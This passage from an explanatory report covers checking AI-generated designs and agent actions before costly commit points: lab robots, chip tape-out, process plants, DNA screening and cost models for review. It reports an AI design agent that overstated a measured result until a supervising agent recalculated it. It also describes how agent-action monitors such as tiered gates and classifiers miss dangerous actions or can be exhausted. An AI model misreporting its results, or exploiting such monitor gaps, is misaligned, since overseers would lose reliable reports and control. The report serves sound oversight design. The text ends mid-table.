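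AutoLabs also checks protocols against the hardware's limits and has a person review them before they run. Results improved considerably when an expert engineer worked with the system, but the expert still overlooked some errors, including missing stirring commands and a stray delay that disabled a timed experiment. Non-experts who answered the system's questions got less accurate protocols than the system produced alone, so human review adds little if the reviewer doesn't know the machine.

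*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tests more directly whether language models recognise danger. In the published version, *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs*, the benchmark has 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios in which models must identify hazards, assess risks and predict consequences. No model scored above 70 per cent on identifying hazards. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

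A score of 70 per cent suggests using such a model to stop dangerous protocols rather than to confirm that corrected ones are safe. Suppose a protocol has three hazards and the model has an independent 70 per cent chance of spotting each. It will spot at least one 97 per cent of the time (1 − 0.3³), which is enough to stop the protocol, so the score doesn't mean that a gate would miss 30 per cent of dangerous protocols. But it will spot all three only 34 per cent of the time (0.7³), so if someone corrects only the hazards it lists, the protocol will often still be dangerous. If the model overlooks the same hazard every time, checking again won't reveal it.

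Text questions also leave out hazards a robot has to see, such as a cracked flask or an unlabelled bottle. Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) address this in *LabShield* with a benchmark for models that work from images as well as text. They note that misreading a risk can have irreversible consequences in a laboratory full of fragile glass and hazardous substances.

A laboratory could let a language model block a protocol but not approve one, and leave approval to fixed limits, simulations and qualified people. The model could catch hazards that nobody had written a rule for. RABIT's rules, for instance, would let a robot pour two incompatible chemicals together as long as the vials were open. Adding the model can't let more unsafe protocols through unless people relax the other checks because of it, but it will block some safe ones.

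### Whether checking slows discovery

Researchers build self-driving laboratories largely for speed. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) identifies repeated experimentation as the bottleneck in much of life science. An independent check that delays every round of experiments could remove some of the benefit.

Software checks often add little delay. RABIT's rules add about 0.03 seconds to a command that takes around two seconds, so a 500-command script would take about 15 seconds longer. The simulator adds another two seconds per command, which doubles the script's running time to over half an hour. Wattoo and colleagues attribute most of that delay to the simulator's graphical display, which they plan to bypass.

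Even the longer delay hardly matters for slow experiments. The protein mixtures usually incubated for 20 hours, and the laboratory still ran 238 plates in the last two months, about four a day, with every design checked against the schema. Replacing rejected designs used computing time rather than robot time. Smith and colleagues didn't run the same campaign without the schema, so its exact overall effect is unknown.

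False blocks delay work and could also lead staff to stop using the checks. At another laboratory that Wattoo and colleagues visited, staff had stopped using safety sensors because of possible malfunctions and frequent false alarms. RABIT raised no false alarms in its tests, but those tests focused on unsafe scripts.

The objection is strongest for new chemistry. A twin can predict the heat from a familiar reaction, but for an unfamiliar one the data may not exist. *Safe-SDL* accepts that the system may then have to assume a large release of heat and restrict the experiment, so the gate is strictest for the reactions with the most left to discover. The laboratory can run the reaction on a very small scale first. A millilitre releases about a thousandth as much heat as a litre, so a mistake does less harm. But a small vessel loses heat more easily, so a reaction that stays cool in a vial may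 still overheat in a large reactor. The laboratory therefore has to measure the heat released by the small run and enter it into the twin before trying a larger one.

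## Checking AI-generated designs before they are built

A design is easy to change while it exists only as a file. If an AI system routes a pipe across a walkway or gives a processor a faulty multiplier, correcting the file takes computing time and perhaps an afternoon of an engineer's work. Mistakes become much more expensive to correct once someone commits money and material to the design, by ordering the masks for a chip, cutting steel for a vessel, making a strand of DNA or pouring a foundation. Designers usually know well in advance when they will make that commitment, so a gate can run checks that would be far too slow for commands to a power grid or a moving car.

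### Tape-out

For a chip, the commit point is *tape-out*, when the designers release the finished layout for manufacture. The factory builds the chip in layers, and each layer needs its own photomask, which works like a stencil. Every new design needs a new set of masks. SemiAnalysis' *the dark side of the semiconductor* estimated the cost of a set for several generations of manufacturing process, where a smaller number means a newer process with finer features:

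| Process | Cost of one mask set |
|---|---|
| 90 to 45 nm | Hundreds of thousands of dollars |
| 28 nm | Over $1 million |
| 7 nm | Over $10 million |
| 3 nm | Approaching $40 million |

*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) puts the cost of a single tape-out at up to tens of millions of dollars. The estimate dates from the industry's move to 3 nm, so today's prices may differ. If the chips come back faulty, the company corrects the design and pays for another production run, called a *respin*. A small correction may need only some of the masks replaced, but the company still has to wait for the factory again.

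Most companies seem to need at least one respin. Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) found that only 5 per cent of respondents who worked on custom chips reported success with their first silicon, down from 14.4 per cent in 2024. Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* reports earlier results from the same series of 32 per cent in 2020 and 24 per cent in 2022.

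The decline is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Recruitment for the survey changed in 2024, so part of the drop from 2022 may come from asking a different group. The comparison between 2024 and 2026 is more reliable, but Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* had only 320 participants from custom-chip projects, so 5 per cent is about 16 people if they all answered. Many of them worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are harder to get right than most chips. Siemens EDA also sells verification software, so it benefits if people think verification is going badly.

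Siemens EDA's survey *AI in Functional Verification* doesn't establish whether AI or anything else caused the fall. Among participants, 82.8 per cent said they used AI or machine learning in verification beyond the pilot stage, but that figure includes older machine-learning methods, and only 9.0 per cent described AI as broadly integrated into their work.

### The checks before a chip is made

*GenAI for Systems* (Tschand, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 275 papers and found that in the most reliable workflows, a simulator, a formal verification engine or a proof tool independently checks what the model produces, so the workflow doesn't depend on the model being right. Chip designers already had these tools before language models could write hardware code.

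*Simulation* runs the design as software on test inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years. Engineers therefore test only a sample, and may miss a fault that only untested inputs trigger.

A test can also be too short to show that a change makes a design worse. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (Itoh and Kadomoto, 2026), AI agents developed a processor while a person set the goals, approved the work and decided when to stop. One change made the processor faster in a benchmark of 10 repetitions, but over 8,000 repetitions the processor needed almost 10 per cent more clock cycles. It had entered a slower state at repetition 238 and never left it.

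Itoh and Kadomoto found the problem by running the design on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure repeatedly. For their final processor, the long benchmark took 24.5 minutes on the FPGA, including preparation time, and 3.91 hours in simulation. An FPGA is the closest thing a chip designer has to a small trial batch, although it doesn't reproduce the finished chip's speed, power use or physical layout.

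*Formal proof* uses software to show mathematically that a design has a certain property for every possible input, for example that no user can read another user's memory. It proves only the properties that someone thought to write down. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes how a chip can fail even though each block is correct and every formal property holds, because the hardware, its built-in software and its power management interact in ways that nobody specified.

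*Sign-off* is the final set of checks on the physical layout. A design-rule check confirms that the shapes meet the factory's limits, such as the minimum gap between two wires. A layout-versus-schematic check confirms that the layout contains the circuit the engineers intended. A timing analysis confirms that signals arrive before the next clock tick.

*From Prompts to Silicon* (Mirfasihi, Dharavath et al., 2026) describes the AI Hardware Design League, a student contest in which 108 teams used language models to write the hardware code for additions to a small processor. The organisers never accepted a model's output as evidence that it was correct, and teams advanced only if their work passed each phase. Twenty-two teams finished all four phases, though some of the others may have lost interest rather than failed. Eleven designs passed sign-off and went for fabrication. Two came from the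 winning student teams, and mentors and professional engineers had finalised the other nine.

The two winning designs had no design-rule or layout-versus-schematic violations. This is good evidence that a factory can make them, but weak evidence that they will work as intended. If a student asked for a circuit that adds and the model wrote one that subtracts, the layout could still match the wrong circuit.

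Even a standard measurement can be wrong. In *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (Yoshioka, 2026), agents based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 designed a circuit that converts analogue signals into numbers. The signal had to exceed noise and distortion by at least 60 decibels in a simulation that included the electrical effects of the wiring. One agent reported 66.99 decibels. A separate supervising agent recalculated results from the raw data instead of relying on reported numbers. Its checks, together with a further investigation by the design agent, led to a corrected figure of 57.67 decibels, which was below the requirement. Relative to the signal, the circuit had about 8.5 times as much noise and distortion as first reported.

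The design agent had used a tool that treated the coupling between two signal wires as coupling to ground, which hid the interference between them. Another reviewer who used the same tool would have got the same wrong answer. The agent then rearranged the circuit and reached 63.71 decibels, enough to pass. But Yoshioka's simulations left out random noise and the small differences between supposedly identical components, so a manufactured chip could still fall short.

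### Who approved VerCore

VerCore is a simple processor that an AI system called Design Conductor designed in 12 hours from a 219-word list of requirements. The startup Verkor, which built Design Conductor, supplied the requirements, a reference simulator and manuals. Krishna and colleagues, who make up the Verkor team, describe how the work passed from one stage to the next:

| Stage | Who or what judged the work |
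|---|---|
| Design proposal | Another agent within Design Conductor |
| Individual modules | Tests that Design Conductor wrote |
| Complete processor | Comparison with Spike, the reference simulator, using a test program that Design Conductor wrote |
| Speed and physical layout | Reports from chip-design software |
| When to stop | The Verkor team, after a certain amount of computing |

The agent that reviewed the multiplier plan approved it with minor concerns. That approval is weak evidence, for the same reasons that a model's review of its own work is. The comparison with Spike is much better evidence because other people wrote Spike. The comparison exposed a serious fault, in which the processor jumped to a new place in a program but still carried out an instruction it should have discarded. But it covered only the programs that Design Conductor ran, and a mistake in Design Conductor's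 test program could have hidden other faults.

The requirements also limited what the checks could find. They included a limit of 1.5 clock cycles per instruction on average. Without that limit, Design Conductor sometimes produced a much slower processor, which no check would have flagged. The requirements also set a target clock speed of 1.6 GHz, but the finished design reached only 1.48 GHz.

Krishna and colleagues mention no stage that needed a person's approval. So far this has risked only computing time, because VerCore had not been manufactured when Kundu wrote about it in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch*, and its layout uses an academic model of a 7 nm process. Krishna and colleagues still think it is critical for experienced engineers to guide systems like theirs.

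In *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification*, Mohammed (2025) gave the engineer more control. An AI agent wrote each part of a processor and its tests. When a part failed, the agent proposed a fix but couldn't apply it until an engineer approved it. The same rule applied when the agent joined the parts and when it tested the whole processor. After a set number of failed attempts, such as three, the engineer could take over.

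Tests of the whole processor always found serious faults that earlier tests had missed. In some designs, two parts used different codes for the same instruction, so they worked separately but not together. Mohammed describes two processors. He loaded one onto an FPGA and sent neither to a factory.

Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, reports that a processor called Frostbite delivered 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simpler core in tests run before any chip existed. On the 15 workloads that AI had not tuned, the figure fell to 3.83. A gate should therefore include some tests that the proposer could not have optimised for.

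### An audit of AI-written verification plans

An AI system that can write hardware code can also write the tests for that code. In *Trust, but Validate the Instrument*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how well such tests find security faults. They planted four faults in each of 31 small hardware designs, 124 in all. One kind of fault might let a user skip an authorisation check, and another might leave a lock open after a restart. The researchers confirmed that each fault could occur with permitted inputs and would change the design's visible output, so a good enough test could find every one.

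The AI system received the correct design and a description of what the design should do. It had to write a plan listing the inputs to apply and the outputs to expect. Trusted software would then convert the plan into a working test and run it on the correct design, to check that it raised no false alarm, and on the four faulty versions.

The first attempt produced nothing because the AI provider's system rejected the required answer format in all eight calls. Xiao and colleagues repaired the format and made 1,860 new calls. The provider accepted 1,857 of the responses, but only nine of the plans passed the testing software's validity check.

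The experiment was at fault because its testing software enforced a rule, missing from the AI's instructions, about how a plan must reset the design. The researchers had made three trial calls beforehand, but these checked the format of the answers and stopped before the rule applied. Even the model answer they used for the trial would have failed.

Xiao and colleagues therefore drew no conclusion about how well AI writes tests. The AI had never seen the rule, so the nine valid plans were valid partly by luck, and the team did not report results from them. It would have been wrong to blame the AI for the failures or to count the 1,857 accepted responses as 1,857 tests.

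For comparison, they also ran a fixed program that used no AI and followed the same template for every design:

| Length of the test | Faults found, out of 124 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 32 steps | 36 | 29% |
| 64 steps | 75 | 60% |
| 128 steps | 78 | 63% |

Doubling the test from 32 to 64 steps found 39 more faults, but doubling it again to 128 found only three more. Detecting the remaining 46 probably required particular inputs or a more specific definition of the correct output. These results don't predict how many real faults this kind of test would catch, because the researchers wrote the faults themselves and used small designs. They do show that running a test for longer can stop helping much well before it has found every fault.

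A gate also needs its own tests before a team relies on it. The team can send a known good design through the whole process, exactly as it will run in practice, then send several designs with planted faults. If the good design fails or a faulty one passes, the team has found a problem with the gate without disrupting production. Xiao and colleagues' trial would have exposed the missing rule if it had continued through the testing software.

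### Process plants

Building a chemical plant involves many commit points, where a decision becomes hard to reverse. The company may order a large pressure vessel months before anyone finishes designing the piping around it, and the supplier then starts cutting steel. *Engineering process plants as code in the age of agentic AI* (Schweidtmann and Demeyer, 2026) identifies this as the point where the comparison with software fails. A programmer can often withdraw a bad release within minutes, but a wrongly specified vessel may already be built by the time someone finds the error.

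Plant engineers currently spread a design over drawings, simulations, equipment lists and 3D models, and copy changes between them by hand. An AI agent that edits one drawing can't tell whether it still agrees with the rest. Schweidtmann and Demeyer propose storing the whole design as linked, machine-readable files under version control. An agent could then work on a separate copy, and software could run four layers of checks before anyone changed the official design:

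| Layer | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | The files follow the required format | A pump's entry has all the required fields |
| Semantic | Different parts of the design agree | A valve in the piping diagram also appears in the instrument list and the 3D model |
| Physical | The plant obeys physics and the limits of its equipment | The mass entering a unit equals the mass leaving it or building up inside |
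| Safety | The plant can withstand faults and keep people away from hazards | A relief valve can handle the worst case |

The layers matter because a small change to one part of a design can affect others. Suppose an agent reroutes a pipe that crosses a walkway. The new route is longer, so the liquid loses more pressure. The pump may then be too weak, and a control valve may be the wrong size. A check of the 3D model alone would pass the new route. Linked files let the software find every item that depends on the pipe and check those too.

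Schweidtmann and Demeyer divide the work among agents, conventional software and engineers. Agents propose changes and coordinate tasks, while specialised programs do the calculations and run the checks. Engineers set objectives, review the evidence and authorise each change. Every proposal should list its assumptions and show which checks ran and which didn't, so that an engineer doesn't mistake a missing check for a pass.

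An AI reviewer could help check qualities that are hard to write as rules, such as whether a worker can reach a valve to repair it. Schweidtmann and Demeyer would treat its findings as evidence for the engineer and wouldn't let it approve anything, partly because a reviewer built on the same model as the designer isn't independent.

They expect checking to limit how fast AI can speed up plant design, since agents can produce proposals faster than anyone can review them. Automated checks partly solve this problem, but they create a new risk that an error in a shared template or check could spread to many plants.

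The paper is a proposal, and its worked example, a 20 per cent increase in a plant's capacity, is hypothetical. Early industrial pilots suggest that the method speeds up design, but the paper gives no figures for them. Demeyer also founded a company that develops software of this kind. Nobody has yet published a standard set of test cases for counting engineering errors in plant designs, so the number of faults the four layers would miss is unknown. A company that wanted to try the method could sensibly place a gate at the authorisation to buy each major item, because a single approval of the finished design would come after some of the steel had been cut.

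### Synthetic DNA

A DNA sequence designed on a computer is only text until someone makes the molecule. Most laboratories order DNA from specialised companies, so those companies are well placed to check designs before making the DNA. Once the DNA has arrived, the supplier can't control what happens to it.

To screen an order, the company checks who the customer is and whether they have a plausible scientific reason for it. Software compares the DNA sequence with databases of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, a trained biologist examines the order and may ask about its purpose or request proof of authorisation. The company makes the DNA only if the answers are satisfactory.

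The supplier's check is independent in a way that most of the others aren't, because the supplier didn't design the sequence and doesn't rely on the designer's software. However, the supplier loses a sale if it refuses an order. Wrongly refusing orders is also a problem, because researchers who develop vaccines have good reasons to order parts of dangerous viruses.

Governments have moved towards requiring these checks, mostly indirectly. In the United States, a 2024 White House framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen orders. This was a condition of research funding, so it didn't cover private companies spending their own money. An executive order in May 2025 gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, and the deadline passed without a new version.

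The UK government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would impose legal duties on suppliers of sensitive biological products, but the proposal has no force until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. Where screening is voluntary, a careful supplier pays for staff and delays that a less careful competitor can avoid.

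### What a hard stop costs

Since October 2023, developers in England have needed approval from the Building Safety Regulator before they start work on a higher-risk building, which mainly means a residential building at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. The requirement follows from the Building Safety Act, which Parliament passed in 2022 after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. Starting work without this approval, known as Gateway 2, is an offence, so a problem at the approval stage can stop all such projects. The rule isn't about AI, but anyone who introduced a mandatory check on AI-generated designs would face the same problem.

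The regulator's target is 12 weeks for a new building and eight weeks for work on an existing one. During 2025, approvals for new buildings were taking about three times the target or longer. The regulator said that around 70 per cent of applications failed to meet the requirements.

The cost of waiting is easy to underestimate because it grows every week. In an invented example, a developer has borrowed £20 million at 8 per cent interest to buy a site. Interest is about £31,000 a week, so a 12-week wait costs about £370,000 and a 36-week wait about £1.1 million. These figures leave out idle contractors, rising prices and the homes that nobody can live in yet.

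The regulator blamed much of the delay on poor applications, saying that some developers didn't show how their building would meet basic requirements for fire safety and structural strength. Under the old system, builders had often settled such details during construction, when mistakes were harder to correct. On this view, a high rejection rate shows that the gate is stopping inadequate applications before construction begins.

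Developers replied that the regulator hadn't explained clearly enough what a good application should contain, that different assessors wanted different things, and that it was hard to get answers during a review. By their account, many of the rejected buildings might have been safe, and the problem was the paperwork.

The rejection rate can't settle the argument, because it combines unsafe designs with safe designs that were badly documented. It would help to know how many rejected applications needed a change to the building itself and how many needed only a better explanation. Unclear criteria could become a bigger problem with an AI system, which can submit revised designs far faster than a regulator can read them.

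In June 2025 the government announced more staff, new leadership and a faster process for the regulator. The regulator set up a central team to assess new buildings, so it relied less on assembling a separate group of outside specialists for each application. Industry bodies worked with it on clearer guidance. In January 2026 the government moved the regulator out of the Health and Safety Executive and into a body of its own. These changes kept the hard stop and were meant to make decisions quicker and more predictable.

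The delays also affected safety. Replacing dangerous cladding on an existing tower can require Gateway 2 approval, so residents continue to live behind that cladding while the application is pending.

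## Deciding which outputs are worth checking

A mandatory check delays good projects along with bad ones, as the Gateway 2 delays showed. An AI system may produce thousands of outputs a day, and a team that checks them all equally will spend most of its effort on outputs that were correct or could have done little harm. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how often the AI makes mistakes, how much harm a mistake could do and how well the check works.

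### When a check pays for itself

As in the earlier cost comparison, *p* is the error rate and *d* is the share of errors the check finds. If *L* is the damage an error would do minus the cost of correcting it, checking an output saves *p* × *d* × *L* on average.

The check costs *c* per output. It also wrongly blocks a share *f* of the good outputs, which make up 1 − *p* of the total, and each false block costs *B* in delay and extra work. Checking pays when

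*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B*

For example, suppose 2 per cent of outputs are wrong, and a $50 check catches 80 per cent of the errors but wrongly blocks 3 per cent of good outputs, at a cost of $200 each. The expected cost of checking an output is $50 + 0.98 × 0.03 × $200, or about $56. If a mistake would cost *L*, the check prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.8 × *L*, or 0.016 × *L*, so it pays when *L* is more than about $3,500.

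False blocks add only $6 to the cost here, but if each one cost $20,000, which is plausible for a building project, the threshold would rise to about $40,000. The calculation assumes that the check comes before the commit point, or at least before the harm.

A single error rate for an AI system can be misleading, because the rate depends on the task. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four language models on six kinds of document work from financial services. On average, the models were right 98.3 per cent of the time when comparing names with a reference list, but 79.9 per cent when reconciling account balances. With the other figures unchanged, a name comparison would be worth checking if a mistake cost more than about $4,100, and a reconciliation if a mistake cost more than about $340. One model was right 92.7 per cent of the time overall but 31.9 per cent on reconciliations.

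### Deming's all-or-none rule

The statistician W. Edwards Deming derived a simpler version of this rule for factories in his book *Out of the Crisis*. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains that a factory can pay *k*₁ to test each incoming part, or skip the test and pay *k*₂ to repair each product that contains a defective part. The factory should test every part if the share of defective parts is above *k*₁/*k*₂, and none if it is below.

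This is the general rule with a perfect check (*d* = 1 and *f* = 0). Checking is then worthwhile when *p* × *L* > *c*, or *p* > *c*/*L*, where *c* is Deming's *k*₁ and *L* is his *k*₂. The price of a replacement part doesn't affect the decision because the factory has to buy one either way.

In one of Deming's examples, a television maker tested every integrated circuit at $0.30 each. Repairing a television with a bad circuit cost $30, so testing would have paid only if more than 1 per cent of circuits were defective. Only 0.015 per cent were, and with 60 circuits in each set, the company was wasting nearly $18 per television. A department store, by contrast, should have checked every transaction even though only one in 1,000 was wrong, because a check cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500.

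In Deming's model, checking half the parts is never the cheapest option, because its cost is always halfway between the cost of checking all and the cost of checking none. This holds only if nobody can tell in advance which parts are riskier. A team often can tell which AI outputs are riskier, so it can sort them into tiers by consequence and decide for each tier whether to check all the outputs or none.

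Deming also assumed a stable error rate. Papadakis, who supervised inspection technology at a manufacturer, points out that the rule requires continuous monitoring and fails if a bad batch arrives while the process is out of control. Several of the production lines he studied never became stable enough to stop full inspection. An AI system's error rate can also change suddenly, such as when the developer releases a new version or users start giving it different kinds of tasks. So "no inspection" should still include some sampling, as SPC for Excel recommends for factories.

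### Where expected loss misleads

Average losses are a reasonable guide when a company can afford the loss many times over. Suppose each command from an AI system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying a $200 million plant, and a $2,000 check catches 80 per cent of the dangerous commands. Each check prevents an average of $1,600 in losses, which is less than it costs, even without counting false blocks. But if the system sends 10,000 commands a year, the check reduces the annual chance of losing the plant from about 9.5 per cent to 2 per cent.

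A company with one uninsured plant might well buy the check anyway, since one such loss would ruin it. It could set a limit on its yearly chance of ruin and find the cheapest set of checks that meets it. The rule also undervalues the check if *L* includes only the company's own losses. For example, a company with $50 million can't pay for most of the harm from an accident that does $1 billion of damage to other people.

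The error rate is often unknown, especially for a new system. If a mistake costs $100,000, the $50 check from the first example is worth its cost when more than about 0.07 per cent of outputs are wrong. A team that has seen 300 outputs without an error can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 1 per cent. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.07 per cent, the team would need about 4,300 outputs without an error.

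Until then, it makes sense to keep checking. If the true error rate is 1 per cent, skipping the check loses about $744 per output on average, while an unnecessary check costs about $56.

Even a measured error rate can be wrong. One of Ahuja's answer keys contained a mistake, so two models lost marks for correct answers, while a third looked perfect because its answers matched the key. The data had passed all the automated tests, and Ahuja found the mistake only by investigating an implausible-looking result.

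### Errors in choosing what to check

A team that wants to check only its high-consequence outputs must first identify them. The *selector* that does this might be a list of commands, a model or a person, and it can also be wrong.

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs. Of these, 500 could each cause a $100,000 loss if wrong, and the rest could do almost no damage. The selector finds 480 of the 500 and misses the other 20 (4 per cent). With the check from the first example, the costs are as follows.

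| Arrangement | Cost of checking, including false blocks | Expected loss from errors that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Check the 480 flagged outputs | $27,000 | $232,000 | $259,000 |
| Check all 10,000 | $559,000 | $200,000 | $759,000 |

Checking the 9,520 unflagged outputs would cost about $532,000 and save about $32,000. It would pay only if each of the 20 missed outputs could cause a loss of about $1.7 million, or if about a third of them were wrong. The second condition can't be ruled out, because an unusual output may be hard for both the selector and the AI system.

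About $192,000 of the remaining $232,000 comes from flagged outputs whose errors the check misses, so the team would gain more from a better check than from a better selector.

A *second screen* is a cheap additional test of the unflagged outputs. Suppose it costs $1 per output, finds 15 of the 20 that the selector missed, and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. The screen and the full checks of everything it flags would together cost about $21,000 and save $24,000. More than half of that cost comes from the full checks, so a screen with many false alarms would lose money. A screen would also be useless if it missed the same outputs as the selector.

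Random sampling is a poor way to catch individual mistakes. If the team reviewed 200 of the unflagged outputs, it would have only about a 35 per cent chance of finding any of the 20. Sampling is more useful for detecting a change in the selector. If the selector began to miss 40 per cent of high-consequence outputs, a sample of the same size would contain about four of them on average. Reviewers only have to decide whether each sampled output belonged in the higher tier, so they don't need to check it fully.

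The selector shouldn't rely on the proposer's judgement of how serious an action is. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists misjudging this as one way an agent can cause harm by honest mistake, such as when it believes a shared resource is only for testing. Claude Code uses a quick model to decide which actions need a closer look. That model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decision. It still missed 6.6 per cent of dangerous actions in a set of 52 from real sessions, which suggests that the 4 per cent in the example may be optimistic.

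*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests sending an action to a person if it is high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence. Including novel actions helps catch those that nobody thought to list.

### Small actions that add up

A selector that looks at each action separately can miss a large loss made up of small ones. Suppose a company reviews payments above $3,500, and an agent sends 40 payments of $2,500 to the same wrong account. The company loses $100,000 without reviewing a single payment. If the selector kept a running total for each receiving account, it would flag the second payment.

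Some combinations of actions are harmful even though no total exceeds a limit. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a password file, puts the passwords into a web address and visits that address, which sends them to whoever runs the site. Fokou's design labels the data as sensitive when the agent reads it and keeps the label through later steps, so that the gate can block the visit. This works only if the software recognises the file as sensitive.

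The agent might also write a harmful program to a file and then run it. Fokou acknowledges that the gate would detect the file being saved and the command to run it, but wouldn't examine the program itself. The instructions for Anthropic's classifier require it to judge the contents of a program the agent has written, not just the command that runs it.

Low-stakes outputs can also share a mistake. If an AI system uses the same wrong assumption in 1,000 designs and each error costs $500, the total loss is $500,000. At the error rate in the first example, a $50 check on any single design wouldn't be worthwhile, but checking a few could expose the shared mistake in time to fix all 1,000.

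### Cheap rules first

Running quick rules before slower checks, as suggested earlier for power-grid commands, can reduce the work of checking an AI agent's actions. Fokou's design has four tiers of checks, and an action moves to the next tier only if the current one can't settle it. Fokou tested the gate by submitting 280 harmful actions directly to it, as if an attacker already controlled the agent.

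| Tier | What judges the action | Attacks it stopped | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fixed rules about the type of action and its target | 43 | Under 1 ms |
| 1 | Pattern rules and a small trained classifier | 163 | 1.9 s |
| 2 | A separate language model, with a default limit of 100 calls a day | 73 | 2.1 s |
| 3 | A person, with a refusal if nobody answers within five minutes | 1 | Not reported |

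The second tier was almost as slow as the language model because of how the software loads the classifier. Fokou expects to cut its time to under 50 milliseconds.

Quick rules that can only reject outputs do little to reduce later checking. If 2 per cent of outputs are bad, rules that reject half of those still leave 99 per cent of all outputs for the next tier. Most of the reduction comes from rules that can also approve outputs, such as one that always allows an agent to read ordinary project files. Such a rule also decides which outputs get checked, so a mistake in it lets bad outputs skip every later check.

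Fokou tried two settings. The default setting sent seven types of action that the classifier often misjudged straight to the language model. It blocked 277 of the 280 attacks and none of the 50 legitimate actions. The strict setting blocked all 280 attacks but also 18 of the 50 legitimate actions. If 2 per cent of actions were bad and each false block cost $200, the strict setting would be better than the default only if a bad action could cause a loss of more than about $330,000.

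These rates probably make the design look better than it is, because Fokou wrote the tests and added rules after early runs exposed gaps. With only 50 legitimate actions in the tests, the default setting could wrongly block as many as about 6 per cent of legitimate actions.

The daily limit on language-model calls controls costs, but an attacker could use it up. The language model stopped 73 attacks in the test, although Fokou says the system would remain safe with only the first two tiers. So if the limit runs out, the software should block any action it would have sent to the model.

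*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) measured how much fixed rules and a language-model judge each contributed. A small language model answered questions that required linking four facts. The fixed rules checked, for example, that the model had given an answer, and that the answer was the right type and not an error message. In some runs, the judge then examined the answers that passed the rules.

The rules rejected 24 results, and in eight of those cases the model's next attempt produced a different answer that passed. The judge rejected three results, one of which led to such a change. The rules required no extra model calls, while each use of the judge required one.

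An agent with the rules answered eight of ten questions correctly, while an agent without them answered none. But the ten were five questions, each asked twice with the same result. The agent with the rules also had a separate safeguard against repeating the same action, which may explain much of the improvement.

Judgement can go wrong in ways that simple rules don't. When the judge reviewed the agent's plans, it rejected all five because they couldn't guarantee what a later search would find, which no plan could have done.

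The judge's one successful correction came after the agent submitted a placeholder instead of an answer. Afoud and Wu later wrote a three-line rule that catches this mistake. They recommend using a judge during development, turning any error it catches repeatedly into a rule, and keeping the judge in operation only for questions of meaning. In a few informal trials with larger models, the judge caught fluent answers that had passed every rule but weren't supported by the evidence. If this pattern holds, the simpler checks will catch fewer errors as models improve.

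Adding a more careful tier doesn't always improve safety. In Claude Code, a slower model reviews only the actions that a faster model flags for blocking, so it can overturn blocks but can't catch anything the faster model missed. In Anthropic's tests, adding the slower model reduced false blocks from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions but raised the share of dangerous actions allowed from 6.6 to 17 per cent. The test included 52 dangerous actions, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

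### Referring only the doubtful outputs

Machine learning researchers have studied a similar choice since C. K. Chow's work on the *reject option*, which lets a classifier decline to answer. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) explains that the penalty for declining must be higher than for a correct answer and lower than for a wrong one, or the option would be pointless.

If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and *c* for declining to answer, Chow's rule is to answer only when the chance of being right is above 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of *c* = 0.2, where that chance must be above 80 per cent. Both 88 and 96 per cent are above this threshold, so a team needs to know only which side of it each output is on.

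Deming compares the average error rate with the cost of a check divided by the loss from an error, while Chow compares each output's own chance of error with the same ratio. Suppose an AI system is wrong 2 per cent of the time, an error costs $5,000 and a perfect check costs $50. The ratio is 1 per cent, so Deming's rule is to check every output, at $50 each. But if the system can identify a tenth of its outputs that have a 15.5 per cent chance of being wrong, while the rest have a 0.5 per cent chance, checking only that tenth lowers the average cost per output to $27.50, including losses from unchecked errors.

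In later work on *learning to defer*, a system learns when to hand a case to a human expert. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) traces the idea to Madras and colleagues in 2018 and Mozannar and Sontag in 2020. The paper considers systems that learn during operation from human feedback on the cases they refer. These systems get no feedback on the cases they keep, which is another reason for random sampling.

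The reviewer must also be accurate enough to improve the result. In simulations in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), an environmental AI system was right 92.7 per cent of the time without review. Referring cases to a reviewer who was right 90 per cent of the time lowered this to 91.3 per cent, while a 95 per cent reviewer raised it to 93.6 per cent. When missed detections had a low cost, total costs were slightly higher with review than with full automation, but when missed detections cost 20 times as much, review cut total costs by 78.4 per cent.

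Ahuja measured how much review a team can skip by relying on a tool's stated confidence. The aim was to leave no more than 1 per cent of the output wrong after a person had reviewed the parts with the lowest confidence. Ahuja chose the confidence threshold using half the cases and tested it on the other half.

| Tool | Share of output a person must review | Average time | Met the 1% error limit |
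|---|---|---|---|
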